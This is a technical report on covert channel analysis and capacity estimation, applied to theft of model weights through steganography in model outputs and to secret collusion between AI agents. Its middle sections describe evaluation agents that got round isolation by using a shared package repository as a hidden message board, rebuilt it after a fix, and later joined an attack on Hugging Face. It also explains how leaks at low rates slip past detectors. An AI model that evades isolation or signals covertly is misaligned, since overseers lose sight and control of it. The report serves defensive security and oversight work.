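# Covert Channel Capacity Limits for Model Weight Theft and AI Collusion

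## Covert channels, and why they matter for model weights and AI agents

In computer security, a covert channel is a path that carries information in a way the system's security policy forbids. The idea comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a three-page note about computers that ran different people's programs side by side. Lampson asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program and be sure that it would not pass the data on to the program's owner. The program needs the data to do its work, and its owner has to receive some information, if only how much to charge.

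Access controls can stop a program from opening files it has no right to, but they do not stop it from leaking data it is allowed to read. Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data into a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious one is to encode data in the amount of the bill, which the owner must see. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and another program could detect the slowdown. Unlike wrong answers, a leak usually gives the customer no sign that anything has gone wrong.

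Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide everything that the program puts into such channels. The customer works out the bill, and the owner can accept it or refuse the job, as with a purchase order. To disguise the program's load on the machine, the operating system would have to slow it down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Because this uses the machine inefficiently, Lampson suggested near the end of the note that customers who could tolerate some leakage bound the channel's capacity instead. Much of the later field builds on that suggestion, with reason, since Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

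### Storage, timing and steganography

The official American definition of a covert channel comes from the Orange Book, the criteria for secure computers that the Defense Department published in the 1980s. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process (a running program) can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

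Whether a communication path is covert depends on the system's security policy. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, compares two policies for the same machine. If the policy forbids two programs to communicate at all, every path between them is covert. If it lets information flow from less secret programs to more secret ones, some of those paths are authorised. Analysts therefore cannot list a system's covert channels until someone has specified who may send what information to whom. The system must also enforce those rules itself. Gligor points out that looking for covert channels makes little sense where any program is allowed to give away its user's files.

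The Orange Book divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value that the receiver can observe. For example, an employee who may not talk to a certain reporter could signal by leaving the office window blind up or down for the reporter to see from the street. Gligor's computer example uses the Unix rule against deleting a folder that still has files in it. A program with low clearance tries to delete the folder, and the error message reveals whether a program with high clearance has put anything inside.

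In a timing channel, the sender encodes information in when events happen. For example, an employee could signal a reporter by ringing their phone at either ten or twenty past the hour, without the reporter ever picking up. Two programs that share a processor can signal each other in the same way, because each can tell from its own waiting time whether the other is busy. Gligor acknowledges that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels, but keeps the distinction for consistency with the Orange Book. As a rough test, a channel is a timing channel if the receiver needs a clock to read it.

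Steganography is the hiding of a message inside permitted, ordinary-looking content. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a picture with small changes to its pixels that carry a message. The picture looks the same as before, but a recipient who knows the rule can read the message. Suppose the employee may send the reporter holiday photographs and hides messages in them this way. An employer could in principle do something about the blind or the unanswered phone without stopping the post, because nobody meant them for correspondence, but blocking the photographs would mean stopping permitted post.

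Lampson's bill, like the photographs, hides information in a permitted message. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and reserved "covert" for channels not intended for information transfer, such as system load. The term is now used more broadly, and this report counts the hidden part of a permitted message as a covert channel because it also breaks the policy. It has a capacity, like any other covert channel.

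Designers can remove some covert channels by changing how a system behaves, for instance by giving each security level its own region of memory, but others come with the hardware. Gligor writes that covert channels will appear whatever the specification, as long as programs share processors, memory and the wiring between them. The current US catalogue of security controls, published by NIST, still includes a control for covert channels, *SC-31*, under which organisations look for such channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. SC-31 is optional and is not in any of the catalogue's standard baselines, including the one for high-impact systems.

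### Bits, entropy and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One window blind gives one bit, and ten give ten, enough to single out one item in a list of 1,024. Eight bits make a byte, so a terabyte (a trillion bytes) holds eight trillion bits.

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a source, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads ninety-nine times in a hundred has less than a tenth of a bit, because guessing heads is nearly always right. Entropy matters here because a hidden message has to pass for normal behaviour. Raising a window blind as a signal will attract attention if the blind is normally always down, but not if it already goes up and down at random.

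Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. If the employee can move the blind once an hour, the channel carries at most one bit an hour. If a cleaner sometimes moves it too, the employee has to repeat signals or use another form of error correction, and the useful rate falls, but not to zero. Lampson had already noted, in discussing system load, that if the program has any effect on the machine, a suitable code will get the information through, perhaps very slowly. Much of the literature therefore concerns rates, which evaluators work out from how long each signal takes and how often noise corrupts it. Older documents use "bandwidth" to mean capacity, which Gligor calls "an abuse of terminology".

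### How a language model writes

The weights of a language model are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, or about 12.5 trillion bits. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its size gives an idea of how much data a thief would have to transfer to steal a similar model.

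A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. When it is near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely one. After "The capital of France is" there is hardly any choice at any temperature, so the entropy is close to zero. At the start of a bedtime story there may be dozens of good continuations and several bits of entropy. The capacity for steganography therefore varies from word to word, and the entropy of the whole response is roughly the upper limit. According to Rinberg and colleagues, published schemes for hiding messages in model-written text come close to that limit.

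The sampler's randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same text every time. Where several words would have been plausible, a fixed seed identifies the one the model should have chosen. This gives the model's owner an advantage over Lampson's customer, because the owner can rerun a logged request on a trusted machine and check whether the words match, a technique known as inference verification.

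In practice they do not quite match. Tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and this nondeterminism restores a little of the room for hiding data that the seed removed. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed untampered responses from four open-weight models and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed.

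### Two threats of very different size

Covert channels worry AI developers because somebody might use them to steal a model's weights, and because AI agents might use them to signal to each other without their overseers noticing. An agent here is a model that works through many steps with tools, often alongside other agents. Collusion means coordination between agents that their overseers have not authorised.

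| | Theft of weights | Collusion between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A compromised server, an insider, possibly the model itself | An agent doing permitted work |
| Receiver | An outsider who can read what the server sends | Another agent |
| Forbidden information | The weights | A confidential fact, or a signal to act together |
| Bits needed | Trillions | Perhaps one |
| Link that has to stay open | Responses to customers | Messages and shared tools |

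In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for theft attempts by state operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. They also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, though the draft has no measures specific to it yet. Their design keeps the network off the internet and physically limits how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights.

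Disconnecting a model suits a laboratory that uses its best models for its own research, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep it connected to customers. Inference providers, the companies whose servers run models for users, often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over one of these servers and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. In their example, the provider has enough daily traffic for the attacker to extract a one-terabyte model in about a day if nobody checks the answers.

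However, the size of the weights also helps the defender. A theft that takes days gives people time to notice and intervene, and one that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A cap on capacity slows the theft, and for weights that delay is most of what the defender wants. The cap gives much less protection to anything small. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a detector on simulated leaks, and some leaks of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 responses allowed. At that rate, leaking weights the size of Kimi K3's would take more than 400 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than nine thousand. The detector's inventors also say that such rates could make bulk theft too slow but do not protect small secrets.

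Colluding agents need to send relatively little hidden data. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) treats the problem as a form of deception, in which two or more agents communicate in a way that other agents cannot detect. Their messages have enough room for this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the hidden capacity of a message as proportional to its length and its entropy per token, and puts that entropy at several bits. The figure is rough and not based on measurement, but even if it is ten times too high, a page of ordinary text has room for a hundred bits or more.

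AI agents have already communicated against their developer's intentions, without using steganography. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software repository they could all access. Some agents wrote to the repository and others read from it, which makes it a high-capacity storage channel in the Orange Book's sense. The investigators could read the messages afterwards and sort them by purpose. The episode is good evidence that agents can find and use a forbidden path that has been left open, but not that they can hide a conversation inside permitted text.

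*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's customer but replaces the untrusted program and its owner with agents that reason about what they are doing. An ordinary program leaks parts of a customer's record without regard to how harmful they are. A strategic agent can choose the most harmful fact, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan, and may need only one bit to send it. A bound on how much can leak still holds, but it no longer implies a bound on the damage. The paper argues this but does not test it experimentally, and the argument assumes that the sender and receiver already share some idea of what the bit refers to.

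Schroeder de Witt also expects problems for audits, which examine a system's design or records to establish whether its limits hold and whether anyone used a channel. An auditor can check for secret signalling by posing as a fellow conspirator and seeing who answers, but this stops working once agents can verify whom they are talking to. It is still unclear how far designers can reduce the capacity of each kind of channel in a system that still does its job, and whether an auditor's certificate means anything when everyone knows the channel is still open.

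## Finding the covert channels in a system

Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the trusted part of the operating system, plus the operations a sender can use to alter it and those a receiver can use to view it. In the earlier Unix example, the variable is whether the folder is empty. An analyst searching for covert channels, as the NIST control SC-31 calls for, has to find every combination of variable and operations that would let information pass where the policy forbids it. In Unix, roughly ten to forty operations can alter or view a typical channel variable, so the analyst needs a method for the search, and Gligor compares four.

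### Following information through the code

Syntactic information-flow analysis starts from source code or a formal specification, which is a description of the system precise enough for software to process. A tool examines each statement and records where information moves. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, even though it doesn't copy v, because anyone who sees w may learn whether v equals k.

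The analyst gives every variable a security level and requires that information flow only to an equal or higher level. Each flow then becomes a formula, such as level(a) ≥ level(b) for "a := b", and a theorem prover tries to prove each formula. Any formula it cannot prove may point to a covert channel.

According to Gligor, this procedure finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the code or specification under analysis, but it also produces many false alarms. When analysts applied one such tool to SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, it left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, 116 of which were false.

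Most of the trouble comes from assigning fixed security levels to variables whose levels can change. An entry in a system table may serve a secret program now and an unclassified one a moment later. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, where the tool would report an illegal flow through a table of message queues. No such flow can happen, because the code checks the caller's permission before writing to the table and before reading from it. The tool would still report one because it analyzes only the form of the statements, not what those checks do.

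The second method also considers what the code means. Analysts trace the same flows but apply the policy only once they know which files or other labelled objects each variable is serving. They then compare the flows with the policy as the code enforces it, including its checks, which eliminates false alarms like those in Xenix. They also learn exactly where the code alters and views each variable, which is where a designer would later put a delay or an audit record. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. A later tool automated much of the work, but parts of the tool have to be rebuilt for systems that implement the policy differently, and someone still has to decide by hand which remaining flows a sender could use.

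### The shared resource matrix

In 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* proposed a method that needs much less to start from. An English description of the system is enough, though code is better. The analyst lists every resource that more than one program can read or change, and splits each into attributes, because one program may see only a file's size while another sees only whether it is locked. The attributes become the rows of a table and the system's operations become the columns. The analyst marks a cell with an R if the operation reads the attribute and an M if it modifies it. In an English description, words like "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words like "set" and "replace" an M.

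The lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) contain a cut-down version of Kemmerer's example, a file system with five operations. Its two attributes are "locked", which records whether someone has locked the file, and "in use", the set of programs that have the file open. The entries in brackets come from a later step.

| | Lock file | Unlock file | Ask if locked | Open file | Ask if open |
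|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | R, M | R, M | R | R | (R) |
| In use | R | (R) | (R) | R, M | R |

In the "locked" row, locking and unlocking both modify the attribute. Opening a file reads the attribute, because nobody can open a locked file, and checking whether a file is locked reads the attribute and reports the result. Since one operation can change the attribute and another can report it, the row is a candidate for a covert channel. One program could lock the file or leave it alone, and another could check whether it is locked.

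The "in use" row covers the set of programs that have the file open. Opening the file adds a program to this set. Locking the file reads the set, because nobody can lock a file that is open. Checking whether the file is open shows whether the set is empty, so this row is also a candidate covert channel.

The bracketed entries in the table come from Kemmerer's rule for finding indirect reads. Without them, the table would not show that asking whether a file is open can reveal whether it is locked. For every R in an operation's column, the analyst finds the operations that modify the same attribute, then adds an R to that column for every other attribute they read. "Ask if open" reads the "in use" attribute. "Open file" modifies that attribute and has to read "locked" to do so, which gives "ask if open" an R in the "locked" row. The receiver tries to open the file and then asks whether it is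 open. If it is not, someone has locked it. Removing the "ask if locked" operation would therefore not close the channel.

The analyst repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. In this small table, that fills all three empty cells. Not every new entry is useful. For example, "Unlock file" now has an R for "in use", but unlocking a file returns no information to the program that does it.

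The analyst then labels each candidate. A candidate is legal if the policy already lets the two programs communicate, and it can be ignored if the receiver learns nothing useful or if the sender and receiver are the same program. The rest are potential channels. For these, the analyst still has to find a way for the two programs to start communicating and stay synchronized, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

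The matrix avoids a major source of false alarms because analysts don't have to assign security levels to internal variables. However, Gligor notes that they cannot show that a single operation is free of covert channels in isolation, which makes it harder to check a new function added to an old system. Gligor also notes that the matrix flags some candidate channels that flow analysis would have ruled out automatically. The matrix covers timing channels in principle but gives no particular help in finding them.

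### Noninterference

The fourth method compares what a receiver sees when the sender is active with what it would see if the sender had never done anything. Gligor takes the definition from work that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. It treats the system as a machine that accepts commands and returns outputs. Let w be any sequence of commands that ends with one from program Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y gets in reply. Let w/X be the same sequence with every command from program X deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

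Y(w) = Y(w/X).

If deleting everything X ever did makes no difference to Y, then X cannot send Y anything. The definition covers the whole history, so it also includes signals that only appear long after X sent them.

Nobody can check every possible sequence, but the later Unwinding Theorem reduces the problem to checking single steps. The analyst labels the system's variables with security levels and treats two states as equivalent for Y if they differ only in variables above Y's level. The analyst must then prove three things: that Y's outputs depend only on variables Y is allowed to see, that no command turns equivalent states into states Y can tell apart, and that commands from a higher-level program change nothing visible to Y. A failed proof indicates a possible channel.

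UC Davis gives an example from the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell design for a secure computer. Two states are identical except that a secret object exists in one of them. A program with low clearance cannot see the object, so the states look the same to it. But if it tries to create an object with the same name, the attempt fails in the state where the secret object exists and succeeds in the other, so the program can tell the states apart. A secret program could therefore signal to it by creating the object or not, even though the low-clearance program never reads anything secret.

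This method does not produce the false alarms of syntactic flow analysis, but it needs a formal specification or source code, and Gligor reported in 1993 that there were no tools for applying it to large systems. He also calls it "optimistic", because the analyst tries to prove that there is no interference. That works well for programs that are supposed to be isolated, but badly for the core of an operating system, where many variables are shared by design. Timing channels are also hard to analyze this way, because the analyst would have to turn the order of events into an attribute of the system.

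Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the Secure Ada Target. According to UC Davis, analysts built the matrix by hand and used it to find two covert channels, one through an attribute for assigned security levels and one through an attribute for assigned types. The matrix is the easiest of the four methods to use or misuse because it is the only one that also works from an ordinary manual.

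### Potential and real channels

A potential channel becomes a real one when somebody finds a sequence of operations that would carry a bit on the running system, and many potential channels never become real. In Unix, for instance, the operations for reading and writing a file share internal code. Analyzing that code reveals flows that happen only in writing mode, so a program that calls the read operation can never trigger them. In Secure Xenix, starting a new process changes the table of open files, but only by raising a count in an existing entry. A receiver that can tell only whether the table has room for another entry can't detect this change.

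Which covert channels exist depends on the access policy as well as the code. Kemmerer's own version of the file system requires write access to lock a file or check whether it is locked, and read access to open it. Under the traditional military policy, a program may write to more secret files but not read them, and read less secret files but not write to them. A secret program can therefore lock only files that an unclassified program may not open, which closes the indirect channel in the table above. The direct channel remains open because the unclassified program has write access to the secret file and can check whether it is locked.

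Which channels an analyst finds also depends on how detailed the system's description is. Gligor compares a matrix built from the Xenix manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code, for the same three variables. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Formal specifications also leave things out. On SCOMP, a significant amount of code had no specification, including the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. The developers considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but it may still contain variables that a sender could use. Neither manuals nor source code covers the channels created by shared hardware.

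For this reason, none of the four methods can prove that a list of covert channels is complete. Kemmerer says that the matrix increases assurance but does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. UC Davis calls it "comprehensive but incomplete" because it does not tell the analyst how to identify the shared resources. Flow analysis and noninterference rely less on the analyst's memory, because a proof covers everything in the description. But the proof does not cover resources that the description leaves out, and there are many to remember. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, concludes that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", including any resource that one program might have to wait for because of another.

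### What an AI system has to supply

To use any of these methods on an AI system, an analyst needs a boundary, a policy and a list of the resources that both sides can access. For weight theft, the boundary separates the machines that hold the weights from everyone outside, including anyone who can watch traffic at the data centre's edge. For collusion, a boundary must surround each agent, or each group of agents that are allowed to work together.

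For AI agents, the policy can change from one job to the next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but lets them delegate work and exchange messages in some. If both kinds of job use the same services, the same matrix entry can be legal for one pair of agents and forbidden for another.

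Listing the resources is harder for AI agents than it was for the computers of the 1980s. Kemmerer assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, whereas OpenAI's July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. He also treats checking ordinary access controls as a separate job, so the matrix is only right if those controls hold. Agents that break into a shared service gain operations that are missing from the matrix, as happened in June 2026 when agents at OpenAI obtained administrator rights on a service they shared.

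Even a carefully made list leaves a large gap, because an analyst using the matrix marks any path the policy allows as legal and does not examine it further. A model's answers to customers and an agent's messages to other agents are both permitted, so the search misses any content hidden in them. The matrix is useful for finding forbidden paths between agents, but it does not measure how much of a model's weights might be leaving in its answers.

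### The July 2026 message board

In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to reach the internet. Since the agents sometimes needed to install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package repository. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network actions as the risks that the controls were intended to address, but it does not list messages between agents. The controls addressed the boundary between the agents and the internet, but the policy also required boundaries between agents.

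The repository crossed those inner boundaries. Wijk and colleagues understand that its makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate or to stop users from communicating through it. Agents could notice each other installing packages before any of them tried to make contact, and the minimal permissions needed to install a package were enough to leave a message. In a matrix, the repository would have had an R and an M for every agent, so an analyst could have found the channel without tracing indirect flows.

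In the spring of 2026, OpenAI may simply have failed to identify a shared resource. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, but Wijk and colleagues do not propose it, and they did not investigate how effective the safeguards were. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message, a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents began to find such notes the next day.

OpenAI reports, however, that an internal team had already observed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the repository as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the repository broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. The failure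 at that stage was in escalating findings to someone with the authority to close the channel, which a better matrix would not have fixed.

The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI took the repository offline, removed the credential that agents had shared, restricted the requests they could make and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new board in the same repository, using a different attribute. Kemmerer's matrix has a row for each attribute because blocking one leaves the others open. The Xenix comparison suggests, though, that an analyst working from a manual might well have missed the second attribute. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the new board later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

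Since then, OpenAI has described a new design for its research clusters, which supplies part of what a covert channel analysis would need. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that this code can still reach. The new boundary is more careful than the old one and treats shared services as possible ways around it. However, most of the measures concern routes out of the cluster, and OpenAI's account does not list the resources that agents still share with each other, or the attributes they can read and change. The company may have good security reasons for not publishing such a list, but without it outsiders cannot check how thorough the search was.

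## Estimating how many bits a channel can carry

After listing the covert channels, analysts have to work out how much information each one can carry. Gligor writes that most decisions about how to handle a channel depend on this figure. The mathematics comes from Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which worked out how much information telegraph lines and other channels can carry. Security researchers later applied the results to computers.

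### Shannon's definition

Let X be the signal that the sender chooses and Y what the receiver observes. H(X), the entropy of X, is the receiver's uncertainty about the signal beforehand, in bits. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the receiver has seen Y. The difference is the mutual information, which is how much Y reveals about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

On a perfect channel, the receiver has no uncertainty about X after seeing Y, so the mutual information is the full H(X) bits. If Y is independent of X, seeing Y leaves the receiver as uncertain as before, and the mutual information is zero.

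Mutual information also depends on how the sender uses the channel. An employee who leaves the window blind up every day tells the reporter nothing, however clear the view from the street. Shannon therefore defined the capacity C as the highest mutual information that any sender could achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the sender chooses signal x. Because of the maximum, the result depends only on the channel and not on the sender's habits.

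Shannon proved that at any rate below a channel's capacity, C, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and that no code can do so at a rate above C. The proof doesn't construct such a code, but evaluators can use the result without knowing which code a sender will use.

The simplest noisy channel is the binary symmetric channel. It has two signals, and noise turns either one into the other with probability e. Its capacity is

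C = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Here h(e) is the receiver's uncertainty about whether a signal arrived correctly. Suppose a cleaner sometimes moves the blind, so that the reporter sees it in the wrong position one time in a hundred. Then h(0.01) is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081, and each signal can carry 0.919 bits.

Shannon gives the example of a line with the same error rate that sends 1,000 signals a second, which comes to 919 bits per second. The figure is lower than the 990 signals that arrive correctly because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong, and it would take another 81 bits to identify them. If half the signals were wrong, the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. The formula gives zero in that case, while counting the correct signals would give 500 bits per second.

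### Treating a computer as a channel

In 1987, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* applied Shannon's definition of capacity to the kind of abstract machine that analysts use to prove noninterference. In such a machine, a user's next output may depend on every command anyone has issued since that user's previous output. Millen therefore takes X to be all the sender's commands since the receiver's previous output, and Y to be the receiver's next output. The period between two outputs is a "trial", and capacity is measured in bits per trial. Other users' commands count as noise.

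If the sender does not interfere with the receiver and the sender's commands are independent of everyone else's, the mutual information is zero. The converse is false. Millen's counterexample is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, shared by three users. Any command from any user flips the state, and the receiver sees the result. The sender interferes, because deleting one of its commands changes what the receiver sees. But if the other users are equally likely to have made an even or an odd number of flips, the receiver sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the sender did, so the capacity is zero.

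In general, the capacity of this machine is 1 − h(q), the same formula as for the blind and the cleaner, where q is the probability that the other users made an even number of flips. If the receiver knows what the other users did, or controls them, it can allow for their flips and the capacity rises to one bit per trial. The capacity can therefore be anywhere from zero to one bit per trial, depending on what the analyst assumes about the other users, and noninterference implicitly assumes the worst case.

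To convert bits per trial into bits per second, the analyst needs to know how often the receiver checks the channel. If it checks so often that the sender has usually had no time to act, each trial carries less than it could. If it checks very rarely, each trial may carry a full bit, but the rate per second falls toward zero. Researchers still measure covert channels in bits per unit of time. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), which analyses systems whose connections change over time, uses bits per period across a boundary and traces the measure to Millen's paper.

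### Signals that take different times

In many covert channels, one signal takes longer to send than another. Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, give the example of a chess program that responds in 1 millisecond when one person is playing and in 2 milliseconds when more than one is. A user with secret information can send a signal by joining or staying out, and another player can read it by timing the responses. A sender who used only the quick signal would convey nothing, so the analyst has to find the mixture of the two that conveys the most bits per second.

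For channels without noise, Shannon did this by counting messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t milliseconds to send. Picking one of them conveys log₂ N(t) bits, so the capacity is log₂ N(t) divided by t, as t becomes very large. In the chess example, every message ends with either a 1-millisecond or a 2-millisecond signal, which gives

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

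A short signal lasts 1 millisecond and a long one lasts 2, so only one message lasts 1 millisecond, but two last 2 milliseconds (two short signals or one long one). The number of possible messages continues with 3, 5, 8 and 13 for each added millisecond. These are the Fibonacci numbers, so as messages get longer, each extra millisecond multiplies the number of possible messages by about 1.618. That adds log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits, per millisecond. The chess program could therefore leak 694 bits per second when nobody else is playing.

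The same reasoning works for any set of signals. If they take times t₁, t₂ and so on, the number of messages grows by a factor x per unit of time, where x is the largest root of

Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1,

and the capacity is log₂ x. For durations of 1 and 2, the two terms are 1/1.618 and 1/1.618², or 0.618 and 0.382, which do add up to 1. Moskowitz and Miller show that these terms are also the proportions in which the best sender uses the signals, so 62% of them should be short. Using both equally often would give 0.67 bits per millisecond, which is only slightly worse.

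Moskowitz and Miller also repair a gap in Shannon's argument. If the signals take 2 and 4 milliseconds, no message lasts an odd number of milliseconds, so N(t) keeps falling to zero and the ratio log N(t)/t has no limit. Capacity has to be defined as the limit of the ratio's peaks instead, and with that change the root equation is still correct.

In a computer, the time a signal takes often depends on the previous signal. Setting a variable to 1 takes no time if it is already 1. Gligor's guide explains a method for such cases that Millen published in 1989, which assumes no noise. The analyst draws a graph with a point for each state of the channel and an arrow for each possible signal, and labels each arrow with its duration. Each state then has its own count of messages, and the capacity is again log₂ of the largest root of an equation that combines them. Most practical channels need only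 two states. If staying in the first takes time a, staying in the second takes time d, and the moves between them take b and c, the equation is

(1 − x^(−a))(1 − x^(−d)) = x^(−(b+c)).

### An example from the 1993 guide

Gligor applies this method to Secure Xenix running on an IBM PS/2. The channel is the inode table, in which the operating system keeps an entry for each file in use. The sender either fills the table or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. Trying to open a file takes 12 milliseconds, whether or not it succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. The computer also has to switch from the sender to the receiver and back, and each switch takes 3 milliseconds.

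| Table before and after | Set (ms) | Read and reset (ms) | Two switches (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, stays full | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Full, then has room | 0.2 | 12.2 | 6 | 18.4 |
| Has room, still has room | 0 | 12.2 | 6 | 18.2 |
| Has room, then full | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Average | 3.05 | 12.1 | 6 | 21.15 |

The two moves between states take 18.4 + 30 = 48.4 milliseconds, so Millen's equation is (1 − x^(−18))(1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4). Its largest root is about 1.03356. The capacity is log₂ of that root, which is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

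The guide also gives an informal formula that Tsai and Gligor published in 1988:

B(0) = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

B(0) is the bandwidth when no other programs cause noise or delay, and b is the number of bits per transfer, which is 1 in most practical cases. Ts is the average time to set the variable, Tr is the average time to read it, including any resetting before the next signal, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. The averages in the bottom row of the table give a bandwidth of 1,000 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6), or 47.28 bits per second.

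The two estimates differ by less than 1%. Gligor reports that on Secure Xenix they were never more than 20% apart when the two signals took about the same time, but the gap can be much larger when the times differ. For a channel whose signals take 1 and 10 units of time, averaging gives 0.18 bits per unit and the root equation gives 0.26. Averaging assumes the sender uses both signals equally often, but a sender could transmit more bits by mostly using the short one.

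To spare ordinary users, designers may slow a channel by adding a delay only where a system call (a program's request to the operating system) returns an error. One signal then takes much longer than the other, and the informal formula underestimates how much the channel still leaks. Gligor prefers Millen's method for this reason and for a more practical one. To draw the method's graph, analysts have to spell out how a sender would use the channel, which exposes any disagreement about what the timings should include.

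### What moves the estimate

The choice of system call can greatly change the estimate. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists how long various calls take in Trusted Xenix, the successor to Secure Xenix. The call that changes a file's size takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking changes the number of free disk blocks, so an analyst who used the expansion time for a channel that signals through that number would greatly overestimate its capacity. The rule is to use the fastest calls that can work together to carry a signal.

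Timings also depend on the machine. Gligor warns that two computers that differ only in memory size can give different results, because the one with less memory spends more time moving data to and from disk. Switching times vary between measurements, so the guide recommends measuring perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum. Since all these times are in the denominator, a computer that does everything twice as fast has channels with twice the capacity. Moskowitz and Miller point out that a small difference on this year's machine may be a severe problem on next year's. In 1999, Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* described hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable.

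Coding also affects capacity, because a transfer can carry more than one bit. Shieh considers channels in which the shared variable is a counter that the sender can raise by any amount. Larger steps convey more bits per transfer, but each additional bit roughly doubles the time spent raising the counter. The number of bits per transfer that gives the highest data rate is therefore limited, and it is larger when switching and reading take up most of the time.

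Noise lowers a channel's bit rate. According to Gligor, other programs that come between the sender and receiver can cut it by up to about 75%.

Analysts also have to consider channels that are used together. If a sender sets several variables before the receiver runs, the system needs only one pair of context switches for all of them. Gligor suggests approximating this by setting the switching time to zero, which would raise the informal estimate for the inode table from 47 to 66 bits per second. If several pairs of programs run in parallel on different processors, the analyst adds the capacities of their channels.

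Shieh notes that channels used in parallel cannot carry more than the sum of their individual capacities, and often carry less. For example, the Xenix call that creates a file checks three shared variables in turn and stops at the first problem. The receiver learns only which check failed, or that none did, so one call has four possible outcomes and reveals at most two bits, although the three variables together could hold three.

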